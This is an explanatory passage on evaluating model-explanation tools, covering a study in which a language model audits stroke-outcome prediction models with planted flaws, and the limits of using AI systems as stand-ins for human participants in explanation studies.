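An auditor may not need an explanation tool. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict stroke patients' outcomes and made 24 flawed copies. Each copy underestimated the risk for a group of patients, reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or had an implausible jump in risk at some value, such as a particular age. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times. It could enter data for invented patients and read the predictions, but it wasn't given attributions or told which models had planted flaws.

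GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits, usually within about 16 minutes, and all three misses involved the smallest of the reversed effects. A script the researchers wrote for these three kinds of flaw found all 24 flaws. GPT-6 Astra didn't have the script's search procedure or its list of known risk factors, but its instructions named the three kinds of problem to report. The audits therefore don't show whether it would have found a kind of flaw that its instructions didn't name.

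It also reported many false or trivial problems. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of these described something real in the model that was too small to pass, but 15% of the 1,089 described something the program couldn't find. Audits of the unflawed models listed an average of 17 problems each. In audits of the flawed models, the planted flaw was almost always first on the list, so a person could start there, but would need time to sort out the rest.

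The result suggests that explanations of models with a few dozen well-defined inputs must meet a high standard. A comment can contain any combination of thousands of words, so it is much harder to cover the possibilities with queries. Highlights may be more useful there for deciding where to start.

### What a stand-in can't show about people

These programs don't get tired or have a queue of comments to clear. The network in the census experiment could process 1,000 explanations for every model, whereas people needed them condensed into charts. In Chen and colleagues' pilot studies, people struggled when each case had three or more features, so the final version of one task used only two. A moderator who has already read 300 comments may pay even less attention to the highlights, and a test with an AI auditor cannot measure that decline.

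People also bring beliefs about what an explanation means. When Chen and colleagues told pilot participants that a positive score meant a feature contributed to a high price, many wrongly inferred that increasing the feature would raise the price further. They kept to this rule instead of learning from feedback, and the researchers had to shorten the instructions. A network trained from scratch has no such belief. People interpreted even the oracle highlights in widely varying ways, although researchers had designed them to reveal the right choice.

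Language models don't reliably answer as people do, even though they have absorbed many human beliefs. Hong and Roth compared a language model's predictions of GPT-4's yes-or-no answers with those of their 28 volunteers. The predictions matched about 60% of the time, with or without explanations, compared with about 50% for random guessing. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models in place of people to compare explanations, and cites evidence that the conclusions of such tests tend to correlate with those of human studies. It treats the tests as a way to decide which human studies are worth running, not as a replacement for them.

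Stand-ins are particularly unsuitable for measuring persuasion. A program trained only to give correct answers would learn to ignore random highlights, but in the hotel review experiment those highlights changed people's decisions.
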